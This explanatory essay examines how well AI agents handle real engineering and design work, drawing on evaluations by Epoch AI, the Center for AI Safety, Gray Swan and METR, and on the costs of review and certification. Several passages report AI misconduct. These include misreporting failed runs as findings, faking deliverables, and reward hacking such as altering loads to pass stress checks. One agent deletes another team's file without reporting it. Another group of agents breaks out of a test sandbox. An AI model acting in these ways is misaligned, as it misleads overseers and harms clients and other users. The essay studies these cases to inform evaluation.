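Two of the projects show what the evaluators look for. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was malformed, and nobody could have built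 a bathroom from it.

The Center for AI Safety found that the agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the time a person would need for the job increased, so these projects don't fit the idea that small errors add up over a long job. The agents couldn't do some short jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some that take a person hours.

### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six models could do the jobs of its own staff, using 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The grading rubric contained what Epoch expects of an employee, whereas most benchmarks have outsiders judge the work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

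Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean the models are two thirds of the way to automation, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A checker that looked only for a completed experiment and a written report would have passed this work.

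Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a second round from November, again with six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of ability. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem if a model has to review designs. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

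A model can average 82% without completing any task. If a task had 20 requirements and a model met each one 82% of the time, independently, it would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task before the October results, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try. Epoch now partly automates that job. Dropping tasks that models can already do makes it more likely that they will complete none of the rest.

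### Satisfying the checker without doing the task

GPT-5.5's bathroom picture is a mild case of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Engineering tasks give agents many ways to do this. Suppose an agent has to reduce the peak stress in the 5 mm bracket from 230 MPa to below 120 MPa. It could thicken the steel, but it could also halve the load in the input file from 400 N to 200 N, and the solver would report 115 MPa. Or it could use a coarser mesh, which averages out the peak at the corner.

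Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. Gray Swan considers it cheating when an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A checker that measured only free space would have given the agent full marks.

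| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The figures for the two Claude models and Grok are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

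These rates matter a lot for how far a firm can trust a pass. If an agent cheats in a share $c$ of its runs and always gets away with it, and a share $q$ of its honest runs succeed, then the share of passes that are fake is

$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)q}.$$

With $q = 60\%$, about 1% of GPT-6.2 Astra's passes would be fake, about 7% of Claude Fable 5.2's, and about 74% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. These estimates are pessimistic, because real jobs may offer fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do, and some checkers would catch the attempt. The ranking is more useful than the percentages, but it differs from Epoch's, where Fable 5.2 did much better work than GPT-6.2 Astra, so a firm needs to look at both kinds of test.

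Making the checker read-only, as in *Frontier-Eng*, stops an agent from editing the scoring program, but the agent could still halve the load unless the checker supplies that too. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The same article mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This research supports the warning in Cawley's (2026) headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, though a cheating rate from simple scenarios is still only a rough guide to how a model would behave when working on a jet engine.

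### What reviewing costs

Someone has to check the work before accepting it, and that can use up what the model saved. Let $W$ be the cost of having a professional do the job, $A$ the cost of running the agent, $R$ the cost of reviewing its work, and $p$ the chance that the work is acceptable. If rejected work is worthless and a professional then starts again, trying the agent first saves money only when

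$$A + R < pW.$$

The Remote Labor Index gives rough values for most of these. Its projects are worth about $580 on average and took freelancers about 25 hours. At Fable 5's rate of 15.8%, $pW$ is about $92, but the testers allowed that model to spend up to $150 per project. A client whose projects reached that limit would have lost money even if reviewing were free. At Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3%, $pW$ is about $241. Spending the same $150 would leave about $91 for the review, which buys just under four hours at the freelancers' average hourly rate.

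Four hours is probably enough to inspect a ring or a bathroom plan, so for this kind of work, using an agent seems to have gone from a likely loss to a likely saving between July and November. The estimate is crude. A client can often repair rejected work instead of throwing it away, which would favour the agent, but a reviewer may also miss a fault that costs the client money later.

Models are also getting cheaper to run, and Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). As a result, review makes up a growing share of the total cost, and human code review was already the bottleneck at Anthropic in June. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models of the time could complete 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The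 experiment measured the whole job, so review was only one possible cause of the delay, and the models are now old.

Handing the review to another model didn't work well in mid-2026, though it would be cheaper. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The center adjusted the judge until it matched human verdicts on older models, then tried it on two newer ones.

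| Model | Accepted by people (%) | Accepted by the automatic judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 18.8 |

The judge ranked the models almost correctly but was two to three times too generous. Checking a deliverable properly means opening and inspecting it in professional software, which agents still operate poorly. To catch the fake bathroom picture, for example, the judge would have had to open the 3D model. An automatic reviewer can still be useful inside the loop, where it improved the agents' work, but a firm shouldn't rely on it for the final decision.

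### Certificates and years of use

Putting a product on sale often takes more than a professional's approval. A company that sells a plug-in device in the European Union must declare that it meets the relevant safety rules and keep the evidence. An airliner's engine needs a regulator's approval. In the United States, a licensed engineer normally has to sign and seal the structural drawings for a public building, and may seal only work that they prepared or supervised.

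Some of the evidence takes a long time to collect. Suppose a firm wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its USB temperature loggers will fail within three years. It would have to run 299 loggers for three years without a failure, by the same formula that required 299 straight successes from GKN's agent.

Firms shorten the wait by heating the devices. Many chemical and electrical kinds of ageing speed up with temperature by the factor

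$$\exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k_B}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right],$$

where $E_a$ is the energy needed to start the damaging reaction, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. With $E_a$ at 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption, loggers at 85 °C age about 26 times as fast as loggers at 40 °C. Three years of use then takes about six weeks to simulate. But steady heat won't crack a solder joint that fails from repeated warming and cooling. That needs a separate test, and someone has to think of it.

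A model could choose parts with good reliability data and write the test plan, but neither it nor a human designer can shorten the six-week delay. The delay reduces the advantage a model gains by designing a board in half an hour, but it doesn't make the model a worse designer.

### Do these requirements limit what models can do, or only what people allow?

On one view, the requirement for a professional's signature is about who has permission to approve a design, so a missing signature isn't evidence that the design is bad. A new graduate may design a sound roof and still not be allowed to seal the drawings. A language model can't hold a licence, pay damages or lose the right to practise.

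The opposing answer is that an engineer needs good reasons to sign off on a design, and that supplying them, including the calculations, assumptions and test results, is part of designing. OpenAI's device for talking to Codex worked as a prototype, but GPT-6 Astra hadn't always allowed for tolerances or the factory's capabilities. Those are faults in the design, whoever signs it. An agent that halves the load to pass a stress check gives the engineer false evidence.

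Hiding who made a design is a practical way to tell whether the design itself is faulty or only its use is restricted. METR's maintainers didn't know which patches came from models, so they can't have rejected patches because a model wrote them. If engineers reject a model's bracket under the same conditions, the bracket is faulty. If they would accept it from a colleague but the law still requires a licensed person to supervise the work, only its use is restricted.

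By this standard, reliability and most of certification concern the product itself, and human designs have to meet the same requirements. Only the signature is purely a matter of permission. It can still rule out end-to-end design by a model, because an engineer who must supervise the work can't just seal a finished drawing. If the design for the theatre bracket listed the model's assumptions (a steady 400 N load, ordinary structural steel and a solid wall), the engineer could check each one on site, which would make supervision much quicker.
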